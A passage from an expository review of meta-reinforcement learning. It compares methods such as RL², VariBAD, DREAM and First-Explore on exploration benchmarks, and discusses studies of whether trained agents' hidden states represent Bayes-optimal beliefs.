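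Because the exact belief is easy to compute here, Zintgraf and colleagues could program a Bayes-optimal agent by hand. It follows an efficient search route, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that knows the goal. A posterior-sampling agent, which walks straight to one guessed cell at a time, often crosses cells it has already checked and needs about six episodes to reach the same level.

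VariBAD reached that level by the third episode. Averaged over 20 training runs, both VariBAD and RL² came close to the Bayes-optimal return, but only VariBAD found the exact Bayes-optimal strategy, in 4 of its 20 runs. Agents that didn't find it lost a little in the second episode because the cells they still had to check were not all on a shortest path from the start.

A larger difference appeared when Zintgraf and colleagues ran the trials for six episodes instead of four. RL²'s return dropped after the fourth episode, while VariBAD's did not. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that RL²'s 128-dimensional hidden state became unstable beyond the length it had trained on, whereas VariBAD's estimate of the task no longer changed with more data. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two agents' networks also differed in size. On trials of the length used in training, the gridworld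 results give little reason to prefer either design.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares RL² with a version that adds predictive modules, on small tasks where the optimum can be computed. Both agents approached the Bayes-optimal return on the easier tasks. Only the agent with predictive modules did so on the hardest version of the dynamic Tiger task, where observations are unreliable, and only that agent learned the Bayes-optimal policy on the oracle bandit task. The RL² objective has the same optimum with or without a prediction loss, so these results suggest that prediction helps mainly by making the optimum easier to find.

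## Tests that require deliberate exploration

When an agent pulls an unfamiliar bandit arm or enters an unvisited cell, it gains information and may also collect a reward. In other tasks, the informative action is never directly rewarded, such as reading a sign behind a barrier that shows which object to fetch. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) built tests of this kind in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*. They argued that end-to-end training does poorly on them because an agent has to learn to find information and learn to use it at the same time.

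### The coupling problem

Each trial in these tests starts with one free exploration episode, as in E-RL², and continues with exploitation episodes that count. If $\tau^{\text{exp}}$ is the record of the exploration episode, the objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M),\; \tau^{\text{exp}} \sim \pi^{\text{exp}}}\left[V^{\text{task}}(\tau^{\text{exp}}; M)\right],$$

where $V^{\text{task}}$ is the return that the exploitation policy earns in task $M$ after seeing that record. One recurrent network can play both roles. In end-to-end training, $V^{\text{task}}$ is the only learning signal for exploration, so exploring gets credit only if the agent can already use what it finds.

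The 3D test of Liu and colleagues shows how an agent can fail to learn to explore. A sign reads "blue", "red" or "green", and the agent must fetch an object of that colour. The right object gives +1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose that early in training the agent wanders past the sign and sees "blue". It has not yet learned to connect the word with blue objects, so it picks up a red key and gets −1. The update makes the whole sequence of actions less likely, including the walk to the sign. The agent then reads the sign less often and has fewer chances to learn what it means. If it guesses the colour without reading the sign, it is right in one task out of three and gets −1/3 on average, so it learns to leave all the objects alone and get 0.

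This is a local optimum because the agent benefits only if it both reads the sign and follows it, so it would have to change both behaviors at once to improve. The bandit with arms K and U had a similar local optimum, but there each pull of U also reduced immediate reward. Here exploration doesn't reduce reward, so ignoring the rewards of the exploration episode, as E-RL² does, doesn't remove the local optimum.

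### How DREAM trains the two roles separately

DREAM, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives exploration and exploitation separate learning signals. It needs one piece of privileged information, a unique ID for each training task. For robot cooks trained in a factory, the ID could be a number for each practice kitchen.

The exploitation policy learns first in the chain of dependence. An encoder $F_\psi(z \mid i)$ turns the ID $i$ into a code $z$, and the exploitation policy acts on the state and the code. Encoder and policy together maximise

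$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\; z \sim F_\psi(z \mid i)}\left[V^{\pi_\theta}(z; i)\right] - \lambda\, I(z; i).$$

The first term is the return. The second, the information bottleneck, penalizes the mutual information $I(z;i)$, which measures how much the code reveals about the ID. If two kitchens differ only in wall colour, the policy cooks equally well with the same code for both, and sharing a code lowers the penalty. In practice, the encoder computes a vector $f_\psi(i)$ and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, and the penalty becomes the squared length of that vector. The noise makes nearby codes hard to tell apart, so the encoder must move the vectors for two tasks apart to distinguish them, which requires longer vectors and increases the penalty.

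None of this requires exploration. The policy can learn that a certain code goes with blue objects without ever having read the sign.

The exploration policy then learns to collect the information that the code contains. A decoder $q_\omega(z \mid \tau^{\text{exp}})$ predicts the code from the exploration episode, and the exploration objective is the mutual information between that episode and the code. DREAM maximises a lower bound on it:

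$$I(\tau^{\text{exp}}; z) \ge H(z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\omega(z \mid s_0)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{q_\omega(z \mid \tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t+1})}{q_\omega(z \mid \tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t})}\right].$$

$H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the code before the episode starts. Only the sum depends on the agent's actions, so DREAM uses its terms as rewards:

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim F_\psi(z \mid i)}\left[\log q_\omega(z \mid \tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t+1}) - \log q_\omega(z \mid \tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t})\right] - c.$$

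The reward is the information gained in one step, minus a small cost $c$ that favours short exploration. With a Gaussian decoder whose best estimate of the code is $g_\omega(\tau)$, it reduces, up to scale, to the drop in squared error:

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \left\lVert f_\psi(i) - g_\omega(\tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t}) \right\rVert^2 - \left\lVert f_\psi(i) - g_\omega(\tau^{\text{exp}}_{:t+1}) \right\rVert^2 - c .$$

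Before the agent reads the sign, the decoder's best estimate is the average of the three codes. If each code lies at a squared distance of 1 from that average, the step that brings the sign into view earns a reward of about 1, even if the exploitation policy can't yet fetch anything. Liu and colleagues describe this reward as dense, which fits tasks where the agent gathers information gradually, but here every earlier step earns nothing.

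At test time, the decoder replaces the encoder because the ID of a new task would be meaningless to the encoder. The exploration policy runs for one episode, the decoder turns the record of that episode into a code, and the exploitation policy uses the code to choose its actions. To prepare the exploitation policy for the decoder's errors, DREAM trains it on decoded codes in every other episode. All the components learn at the same time, and both policies use Q-learning.

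### A bandit in which one action reveals the task

Liu and colleagues analyse the coupling problem in a bandit small enough for a table of values. Say there are eight actions and eight tasks, and the agent explores for one step and then exploits for one step. In the first step, one action reveals the task and the other seven reveal nothing. In the second, a different action gives a reward of 1 in each task. An agent that explores well gets 1 every time, while one that doesn't has to guess and gets 1/8 on average.

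Tabular RL² values each exploration action by the highest exploitation value in the table after that action. After an uninformative action, all tasks look alike, so lucky guesses from every task update the same entries, which soon settle near 1/8. After the revealing action, the table has separate entries for the eight tasks. These start low and each needs its own lucky guess, so at first the revealing action has the lowest value even though it is the best choice. If the agent then picks the highest-valued action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, it tries the revealing action about once in 80 trials.

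DREAM's exploration values depend on the decoder instead. The decoder can learn that the revealing action identifies the task from a single occurrence of that action, whatever the agent does afterwards.

The proof covers a longer version, with $T$ steps per episode. One sequence of actions reveals the task, and each task rewards a different sequence. Let $n = |A|^T$ be the number of possible sequences, which is also the number of tasks. The expected number of trials before the exploration policy is certain to be optimal, and to stay so, is

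$$\text{DREAM: } O(n \log n), \qquad \text{RL}^2\text{: } \Omega(n^3 \log n).$$

The cube appears because RL² learns about a given task only when one trial combines that task, the revealing sequence and the rewarded sequence. This happens with probability $1/n^3$. With $n = 8$, RL² needs about 1,400 trials on average to collect all eight combinations, whereas DREAM needs a few dozen. RL² needs more trials than DREAM by a factor of at least order $n^2$, which grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

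This result is narrower than the sign example suggests. The proof assumes that both learners act uniformly at random throughout, so a low value never keeps the agent away from the revealing action. It therefore measures how slowly the signal for exploration forms, but not the effect of the trap itself. In simulations with less random behaviour, Liu and colleagues found that DREAM learned faster and RL² more slowly, which is consistent with the trap. The proof also uses tabular learners, which can't generalise, while a network that has learned to follow the sign in seven tasks may manage the eighth. The RL² agent of Wang and colleagues learned to pull a low-reward but informative arm, so coupling doesn't always prevent end-to-end training from working.

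### When DREAM's objectives lead to the best policy

An agent can maximise separate exploration and exploitation objectives and still earn less than it could. But Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent trained with DREAM earns as much in its exploitation episodes as one that knew the task from the start. The networks must be able to represent the optimal policies, encoder and decoder, and training must find them. The exploration episode must be long enough. Every task must also be ergodic, which here means that the agent can't get stuck and can visit everything relevant within one episode. More exploration episodes can replace this last assumption.

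The guarantee doesn't cover exploration that is too short to recover the whole code. In that case the agent has to choose what to find out, and the information gain gives no extra weight to the facts that matter most for the return. DREAM also doesn't count reward lost during exploration, so it can't weigh that loss against reward gained later.

### Buses, fridges and a sign

In common benchmarks, such as running at an unknown speed, an agent can explore well by trying one possible solution after another. Liu and colleagues therefore designed four tests in which the agent also receives a goal that changes between episodes, so its exploration has to be useful for any goal that might come next.

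The experiments compared DREAM with E-RL², VariBAD and IMPORT, a method by Kamienny and others that also uses task IDs. IMPORT trains one policy on encodings of the task ID and encodings of the history, and trains the two kinds of encoding to be similar. For PEARL, the comparison used the calculated return of ideal posterior sampling. Results were averaged over three seeds, and each trial had one exploration episode and one exploitation episode.

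In the two bus tests, the agent has 20 steps to reach one of four corners of a grid and loses 0.1 reward per step. Four coloured buses each lead to a different corner, and their destinations vary by task. One version adds grey buses that are never useful. DREAM learned to ride three coloured buses and infer the destination of the fourth, an exploration strategy that allows the best possible return. Without the bottleneck, it wasted its exploration on grey buses and got low returns. When the bottleneck was included, the codes of the 576 tasks fell into 24 clusters, one for each arrangement of the coloured buses, so the encoder had discarded information about the grey buses as intended.

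The other version has no grey buses but includes a map that shows all the destinations. DREAM learned to visit the map during exploration and then took the right bus. IMPORT and E-RL² did not usefully explore the buses or the map. They walked to the goal and earned the return an agent could get without exploring. VariBAD reached the same return after about three million steps. Giving each map task three different IDs did not affect DREAM's final return, so IDs don't have to match tasks one to one.

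In the cooking test, three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, and the agent must put two of them in a pot in the right order. DREAM learned to open every fridge while exploring and then fetched the ingredients directly. E-RL² opened the fridges only sometimes, and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's. IMPORT could cook when it received the ID but not without it. It had the same privileged information as DREAM, so having the IDs is evidently not enough if the same return trains both exploration and exploitation.

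DREAM was also near-optimal on a kitchen it had not encountered in training. But Liu and colleagues held out only one of the 64 possible kitchens, and only its combination of fridges was new. Each fridge had appeared with the same contents in 15 training kitchens.

The sign test uses camera images of 80 by 60 pixels. The agent starts on the far side of a barrier from the sign and has to walk around it to read the colour. Only DREAM learned to do this, while the end-to-end agents stayed away from the objects and earned returns close to 0. The test shows that DREAM can find a distant clue from images, but it gives almost no evidence about generalisation to new tasks, because its three tasks all occur in training.

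The comparison with VariBAD also needs some caution. Liu and colleagues built their own version on Q-learning, without the KL term, after finding that it worked better that way. In the sign test they also removed state prediction, because predicting whole images was too hard. Their version then had only rewards to predict, and an agent that never touches an object sees no rewards.

### Why a perfect belief doesn't rescue posterior sampling

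The line for PEARL in these tests is an upper bound on its performance. Liu and colleagues assumed that the agent had the exact belief over tasks and the best policy for every task, so poor learning can't explain its shortfall.

The shortfall comes from how posterior sampling chooses actions. In the bus test, the agent samples one arrangement of buses, assumes it is true and rides the bus that would lead to the current goal. If this reveals the destination of one bus, then when the next episode brings a new goal, the agent knows the right bus in a quarter of cases and otherwise has to choose among three, so its first choice is right only half of the time. An agent that had spent the free episode riding three buses would always choose correctly.

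Posterior sampling does worse with the map and the sign. It never leads an agent to them because, like the eleventh arm in Wang and colleagues' bandit, they are of no use to an agent that already knows its task.

### First-Explore, for exploration that costs reward

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, study trials in which reward from every episode counts towards the total. They argue that training on total reward can get stuck, as with arms K and U, when exploring lowers immediate reward and increases later reward only if the agent then exploits reliably. They present this problem as previously unrecognised, although Liu and colleagues had described a similar one in which exploring did not itself lower reward.

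First-Explore trains an explore policy and an exploit policy as two outputs of one transformer. It needs no task IDs. The two policies take turns within a trial:

1. The explore policy plays an episode, which joins the shared record of the trial.
2. The exploit policy reads that record and plays one episode for reward.
3. If the exploit episode at least matches the best exploit return so far, the exploit policy learns to imitate it. If it beats that return, the explore policy also learns to imitate the exploration episode that came just before.

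The explore policy's training signal excludes losses during exploration. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploration episodes, with exploitation for the rest of the trial, and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

Their treasure room shows how much exploration can reduce reward. Eight hidden objects lie in a dark 9×9 grid, with values spread evenly between −4 and 2, and a trial has ten episodes. A new object has an average value of −1. Only a third of the objects are positive, and those average 1, so an agent that returns only to positive objects gains an average of 1/3 per later episode for each object it has tried. It must therefore exploit correctly in more than three later episodes to make up for the first visit, and an agent that can't do this reliably would get more reward by standing still.

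In the bandit test, the first of ten arms always pays 0.5, and the average payouts of the others follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the third test, Ray Maze, the agent navigates by 15 distance readings. Each of three objects is worth +1 with a probability of 30% and −1 otherwise. Norman and Clune trained each learned method five times and also made easier versions of the first two tests, in which exploring costs nothing on average:

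| Test | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | – | – |
| Treasure room, values from −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure room, values from 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

HyperX is VariBAD plus a novelty bonus that fades during training. Both methods are missing from the bandit rows because Norman and Clune could not get either to work well on bandits.

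The two bandit rows are the clearest evidence. Raising the safe arm's payout from 0 to 0.5 can't lower the best achievable return, yet the return of RL² fell by half. Four of its five runs pulled the safe arm 100 times and earned exactly 50. Thompson sampling earned 123.3 here, so always pulling the safe arm wasn't optimal, as it can be in Lange and Sprekeler's bandits, and the failure lay in training. In Ray Maze, where the best possible average is at most 0.64, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot.

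Not all of First-Explore's lead comes from separating exploration from exploitation, because it also used a different training rule from the other methods and won on the easier versions too. In the treasure room, it trained for about 50 hours per run, compared with 10 for the other methods. The extra training time probably matters little, because RL² and VariBAD learned to stand still almost immediately, and training HyperX for ten times as long didn't help.

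First-Explore also only partly separates exploration from exploitation. The explore policy gets credit only when the exploit policy improves on its best return, so its training still depends on how well the exploit policy performs. When exploitation is poor, the explore policy gets no training signal, whereas an RL² agent is trained not to explore. DREAM removes this dependence more thoroughly, but Norman and Clune object to its reliance on task IDs. The encoder can't learn anything about a task from an arbitrary ID until the agent has practised that task, so DREAM suits a fixed set of tasks better than an endless supply of new ones.

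Norman and Clune also name two weaknesses of their method. The explore policy prepares only for the next exploit episode, so it may explore in an order that wastes effort later. It also ignores penalties, so a robot trained this way could cause damage while exploring.

### Other ways to divide the roles

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, put both roles into one policy with an adjustable setting $\alpha$. In a simplified form, their policy chooses actions to maximise

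$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{exploit}} + \alpha\,Q_{\text{explore}} .$$

$Q_{\text{exploit}}$ is the value of an action under the agent's current estimate of the reward function. $Q_{\text{explore}}$ is higher for actions that lead to situations that are new within the trial or to steps that the agent's model of the dynamics predicts badly. Training uses many values of $\alpha$, so the user can choose one at test time. In a 5×5 grid with sparse rewards, agents that began with a high $\alpha$ and then exploited did better over six episodes than agents that exploited throughout. On robot-arm tasks, the exploring agent moved its gripper to new parts of the table in each episode, while the reward-following agent mostly repeated its first attempt.

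This exploration reward has no equivalent of DREAM's bottleneck, so an agent that seeks novelty would probably ride the grey buses as readily as the coloured ones.

Several projects with language-model agents keep one policy and one kind of reward, and change only which episodes' rewards count in training. *MAGE* (2026) trains on the reward of the final episode in a series. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) counts every episode's reward by default but can set the reward of chosen exploration episodes to zero, as E-RL² does. These designs let an agent explore without a penalty for low reward, but the agent still learns to explore from the rewards of later exploitation.

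### The case for a single objective

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposes that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if the same task recurs for several episodes, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits an action with rewards from later episodes. When all three conditions hold, the objective is essentially that of RL².

The agent is a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action. One test is Frozen Lake, a small gridworld where the agent must find a goal without falling into holes. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an agent that knows the map, the fine-tuned agent scored 0.67 when a task lasted 30 episodes on average. The score fell to 0.25 with three episodes per task and to about zero with one. Cutting the memory from 1,024 to 256 tokens lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

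These results show that the agent needs recurrence and memory to do well, but they don't isolate exploration. Even an agent that explored perfectly would score lower if the task changed after every episode or the agent forgot what it found, because it couldn't use the information.

The third condition was less strict than expected. In the bandits, removing credit for later episodes did not noticeably hurt performance. The paper conjectures that this is due to "pseudo-Thompson sampling": when evidence is limited, the transformer's value estimates vary almost at random with the details of its context, so the agent's choices resemble samples from a belief. In Frozen Lake, however, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Even the full agent sometimes never found the goal there, or kept walking into walls.

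### What divides the two sides

Liu and colleagues accept that an end-to-end agent can in principle represent the best exploration strategy and that the objective rewards it, but they dispute that training will find it. The 2025 experiments avoid much of this difficulty because all their training episodes came from uniformly random actions, so a low estimate for an informative action could not make that action rarer in the data. This removes the feedback loop that keeps the agent stuck in the sign task. Liu and colleagues' own proof also assumes uniformly random actions, and under that assumption tabular RL² does eventually learn to explore, but slowly.

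Data from random actions can replace deliberate exploration only where those actions reveal the useful information often enough. They do so constantly in a bandit with three arms, but rarely in a large room with a sign behind a barrier. In the tabular example, the chance that they do so shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

The tasks also differ. In a bandit or in Frozen Lake, the agent finds information by taking actions that could earn reward, so learning to pursue reward already produces some useful exploration. Reading a map or a sign is a separate skill that helps only if the agent can also use what it reads. It also matters how much reward the agent must give up to explore, as the drop in RL²'s return between Norman and Clune's two bandits shows. End-to-end training is therefore most likely to succeed when seeking information resembles seeking reward, sacrifices little reward,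 and helps even an agent that uses the information poorly.

The agent's abilities before meta-training may matter just as much. The coupling problem is worst when the agent must learn both to explore and to use what it finds from scratch. A pretrained language model can often already act on a clue it reads, so exploration has a useful training signal from the start. The results of *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) are consistent with this. Its method, LaMer, trains language agents on rewards across several episodes and has them reflect on feedback between attempts. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site, though some of that gain may come from the reflection.

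## What the network's internal state contains

So far, the evidence about RL² agents has come from the rewards they earn. A near-optimal return means that the hidden state holds enough information to choose good actions, but that information could take many forms. In a two-armed bandit, the belief depends only on the number of wins and losses on each arm. A network could store those four numbers, store a list of every pull, or follow a rule of thumb that picks the same arms on the training tasks. All three agents would earn the same reward in training but could behave differently on new tasks.

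### Why decoding a belief is weak evidence

Researchers usually look for a belief by trying to decode it. They record the agent's hidden states, compute the true belief at each step with Bayes' rule, and train a second network to predict that belief from the hidden state. If the predictions are accurate, the hidden state contains the information needed to compute the belief.

The second network, which decodes the belief from the agent's hidden state, may be computing the belief itself. Given a list of every pull and its result, a decoder can learn to count the wins and losses even if the agent never did. An untrained recurrent network keeps something like this list, because its random weights mix every input into the hidden state, so different histories almost always lead to different states. Mikulik and colleagues often found no significant difference between trained and untrained networks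 in how well they could map the hidden state onto the belief, and they suspect that this "reservoir effect" is the reason.

Two to four directions accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the networks' hidden states before training and 88% to 97% after it, so a simple-looking hidden state isn't a sign of learning.

### State-machine simulation

Mikulik and colleagues therefore adapted a stricter test from theoretical computer science. A recurrent agent with fixed weights is a state machine. From its previous state $s_{t-1}$ and the new input $x_t$, it computes a new state and an output:

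$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}).$$

The Bayes-optimal agent is a state machine too. In a bandit, its state is the set of win and loss counts, $g$ adds one to a count, and $f$ gives the best arm for those counts.

Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ translates the states of $N$ into states of $M$ so that, for every state $s$ that $N$ can reach and every input $x$,

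$$\phi(g_N(x,s)) = g_M(x,\phi(s)), \qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M(x,\phi(s)).$$

The first condition means that updating the state and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then updating it. The second means that both machines give the same output. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Real networks only meet these conditions approximately, so Mikulik and colleagues measured the errors. They fed the same inputs to both machines, trained a small network to serve as $\phi$, and calculated two quantities on new trials:

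- The state dissimilarity $D_s$ is the mean squared difference between the translated state and the state that the other machine was actually in.
- The output dissimilarity $D_o$ compares the first machine's output with what the other machine does from the translated state. For predictions it is a difference between probability distributions, and for bandits it is a difference in reward, since two arms can be equally good choices.

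Each quantity can be measured in both directions. Translating from the agent to the Bayes-optimal machine tests whether the agent's state determines the belief, so a low $D_s$ in this direction means only that the belief can be decoded from the agent's state. Translating in the other direction tests whether the belief determines the agent's state.

Suppose the task is to predict flips of a coin with unknown bias. The Bayes-optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, with two heads and one tail. If the network's state differs between the two sequences, no function of the counts can produce both states. The best $\phi$ can do is output their midpoint, which leaves some error however powerful $\phi$ is. Mapping from the optimal predictor's state to the network's can therefore detect a network that remembers more of the history than it needs.

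### Near-optimal agents that remember too much

Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, with 20 steps per trial and ten training runs per task. In the prediction tasks, the network had to give probabilities for the next coin toss, or for the next draw from another distribution with unknown parameters. The best strategy could be computed for all 14 tasks.

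The trained networks were near-optimal on both the prediction tasks and the bandits, and example trials suggest that they remained near-optimal when a trial ran to 30 steps. Training runs that differed early on converged to the same behaviour. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network that received only the last few steps, performance dropped sharply, so the tasks required memory.

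Both dissimilarities were low after training in the direction from agent to Bayes. From Bayes to agent, the state dissimilarity was also mostly low, but the output dissimilarity often wasn't. Mikulik and colleagues believe that the networks still distinguished between histories that lead to the same belief. This would be unsurprising, since nothing in the training objective penalises extra memory.

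Their procedure may have added to the error. They compared only as many of the hidden state's main directions as the belief has dimensions. To translate a belief back into a full hidden state, they set the other directions to their average values, which discarded any useful information in those directions, whether or not it was part of the belief.

The title *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* is therefore accurate in only one direction. One can interpret the network's states as beliefs and use those beliefs to predict its outputs, but the network is not a minimal Bayesian machine.

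### Adding a prediction loss to a matched RL² agent

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo and colleagues used the same test to see whether a different training signal would produce a more compact belief. Their RL² agent had a recurrent layer of 256 units, followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units and then the policy. Their predictive agent had the same layers plus two decoders. Its encoder learned only by predicting the next observation and reward, with a KL penalty on changes of belief like VariBAD's. It received no gradient from the policy. Predicting only the next step suits problems where the hidden fact changes during the trial, unlike VariBAD's prediction of the whole trial.

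The agents trained on six classes of task:

- a standard two-armed bandit, with 40 pulls;
- a dynamic bandit, whose arms switch between better and worse payout rates over 300 pulls;
- the stationary Tiger task, described below;
- a dynamic version of Tiger;
- the oracle bandit, with 11 arms and six pulls, where one arm pays little but reveals which of the others is best;
- a cart on a track, which has to find out from noisy rewards whether its goal is on the left or the right.

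In the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a noisy report of where the tiger is. If reports are 80% accurate, two matching reports make it 94% likely that the tiger is behind the door they indicate, and opening the other door then gives an average reward of 3.5. After only one report, the average would be −12. If reports are 70% accurate, the agent needs three matching reports before opening a door is worthwhile. In the dynamic version, the tiger changes sides with a probability of 10% at each step, so older reports become less reliable.

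The table gives the state dissimilarity from the belief to the bottleneck layer, in hundredths, and shows where RL² came close to the Bayes-optimal return:

| Task | RL² | Predictive agent | RL² near-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | 2.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Stationary Tiger, 80% accuracy | 8.0 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 6.3 | 1.8 | Yes |
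| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.1 | 2.3 | No |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | No |
| Cart with hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | Yes |

An RL² agent can evidently act almost optimally without a compact belief. Decoding alone would have given a different impression, because on the dynamic Tiger task with 80% accuracy, the belief was at least as easy to read out of RL² as out of the predictive agent. The dissimilarity from agent to belief was 0.04 for RL² and 0.10 for the predictive agent.

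The compact belief also appeared only in the bottleneck. In the two-armed bandit, the recurrent layers scored 11.4 for RL² and 21.4 for the predictive agent. The predictive agent's recurrent layer still held a lot of unneeded history, which the bottleneck filtered out.

An error measured in an agent's own activations depends on how large those activations are, and Kuo and colleagues do not describe rescaling them. The KL penalty could therefore reduce the predictive agent's errors by making its activations smaller. Output dissimilarity doesn't have this problem, and on the oracle bandit it was also lower for the predictive agent, at 3.3 against 12.0 in the direction from belief to agent.

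Wang and colleagues' RL² agent solved nearly the same problem in 2016, but with each reward value encoded as a separate category. In Kuo and colleagues' version, the reward is a plain number, so the network has to turn the difference between 0.3 and 0.4 into a choice between arm 3 and arm 4. There, RL² learned to pull the oracle arm first but didn't use the information consistently because it lacked a usable representation of it.

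### Which part of the design matters

Kuo and colleagues' experiments help separate the effects of the prediction loss, the blocked gradient and the narrow layer, at least on small tasks.

The narrow layer alone doesn't explain the compact belief, because Kuo and colleagues' RL² agent had one too. Blocking the policy's gradient mattered little in most tasks. When the researchers let that gradient train the encoder alongside the prediction loss, the bottleneck came slightly closer to the belief in the two-armed bandit but moved away from it in the oracle bandit, where the output dissimilarity from belief to agent rose from 3.3 to 8.6. Removing the KL penalty had a larger effect, raising the same measure to 59.3 in the oracle bandit, although some results for the dynamic bandit improved slightly. Prediction therefore seems to be the main source of the compact belief, with the KL penalty important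 on some tasks.

The exact width of the bottleneck mattered less. In the oracle bandit, widths of one or two gave poor returns and high dissimilarities, while larger widths, up to 32, worked about equally well.

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether a better representation helps when the task changes. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy and tested them, without further training, at 80%. The predictive agent's return was −15.94, close to that of agents trained at 80%, while RL² earned −25.56. This comparison doesn't isolate generalisation, because RL² was already the worse agent at 70%. If returns are discounted as the task description specifies, an agent that always listened and never opened a door would earn between −15.7 and −17.4, depending on trial length. The predictive agent may therefore have done well mainly by avoiding bad guesses.

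In a second test, the agents trained on oracle bandits where the best arm was always one of arms 1 to 5, then continued training on bandits where it was one of arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new bandits significantly faster. Its weights were still changing, so the result concerns retraining rather than adaptation through memory.

### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

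Mikulik and colleagues conclude that meta-trained agents are structurally equivalent to Bayes-optimal ones "to a large extent", whereas Kuo and colleagues conclude that conventional meta-reinforcement learning fails to capture the minimal belief. Yet both found that, in the standard bandit, the network's state determines the belief more reliably than the belief determines the state. Much of their disagreement is about how compact a representation must be to count as Bayesian.

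The comparisons also differed. Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, which favors the trained networks. Kuo and colleagues compared RL² with an agent whose training encourages a compact belief. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues took their test histories from the trained network, whereas Kuo and colleagues took theirs from the Bayes-optimal agent. Using the optimal agent's histories makes the test harder for an RL² agent that has learned a poor strategy, because it will rarely have encountered such histories.

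Differences between the tasks explain the rest. Mikulik and colleagues used only problems in which the hidden parameters stay fixed and simple counts or averages are enough to summarize the evidence. In the later paper, RL² fell short when the hidden fact changed and the evidence was poor, or when the agent had to work out from a number which arm to choose. Neither paper studied problems too large for an exact Bayesian solution, where researchers most need to know what the network has learned.

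### An agent that carries over only the task's identity

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, studied what the hidden state contains by comparing agents' behavior, without reading the state itself. They built a control agent, RL¹, whose memory is cleared after every episode but which is given the task's identity from the second episode on. They argue that if RL¹ behaves like RL², then what RL² carries between episodes must be a belief about the task's identity.

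The experiments used two environments with two tasks each. In the first, one of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. Over ten pulls, both agents averaged a total reward of 9.5, because they guessed on the first pull and chose the paying arm on every later one. In the second, the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second, taking 15.5 steps on average.

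The match shows that the task's identity is enough to produce this behaviour, but not that RL² stores that identity. A simple rule could produce the same behaviour without any belief about the task. In the bandit, an agent can repeat its last action if it was rewarded and switch if it wasn't. RL² receives its last action and reward as inputs, so this rule needs no hidden state. In the corridor, an agent can keep walking in the direction of its last action and turn around at an empty end. After a success, the last action still points towards the goal, provided that this input is kept through the reset.

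Alver and Precup also use the belief hypothesis to explain earlier failures of RL². They suggest, for example, that RL² does poorly with sparse rewards because the agent can't update its belief until it receives a reward. But a Bayesian agent also updates its belief when it finds a maze cell empty, so difficulty in training is a more likely explanation.

### What happens after the agent has adapted

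In larger tasks nobody can compute the exact belief, so Li and colleagues looked for patterns in how the hidden state changes. They trained agents on several video games and on 10×10 mazes where the agent sees only the 3×3 cells around it. They then let each agent repeat the same task until its behaviour settled.

In the settled phase, the hidden state went around a closed loop, once per episode, even though nobody reset it between episodes. The loops appeared with different recurrent units and training algorithms, and each task had its own. Li and colleagues identify them as limit cycles, which are loops that a system returns to after a small disturbance. To test this, they ran the agent twice, with a tiny disturbance in the second run, and measured how the gap $\delta$ between the runs changed over $K = 1{,}000$ steps. Up to a negligible difference in scaling, their indicator is

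$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}.$$

Disturbances mostly faded in trained agents but grew in random networks. This fits the reservoir effect. A random network preserves or magnifies small differences in its history, so a decoder can recover a lot from it, but its memory is also easily disturbed.

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to repeated episodes. Each reset gives the network a similar series of observations, and a network in which disturbances fade will settle into the same rhythm. For a loop to last, the hidden state must also generate the actions that lead to those observations again. Li and colleagues found loops that met this condition in trained networks but not in random ones.

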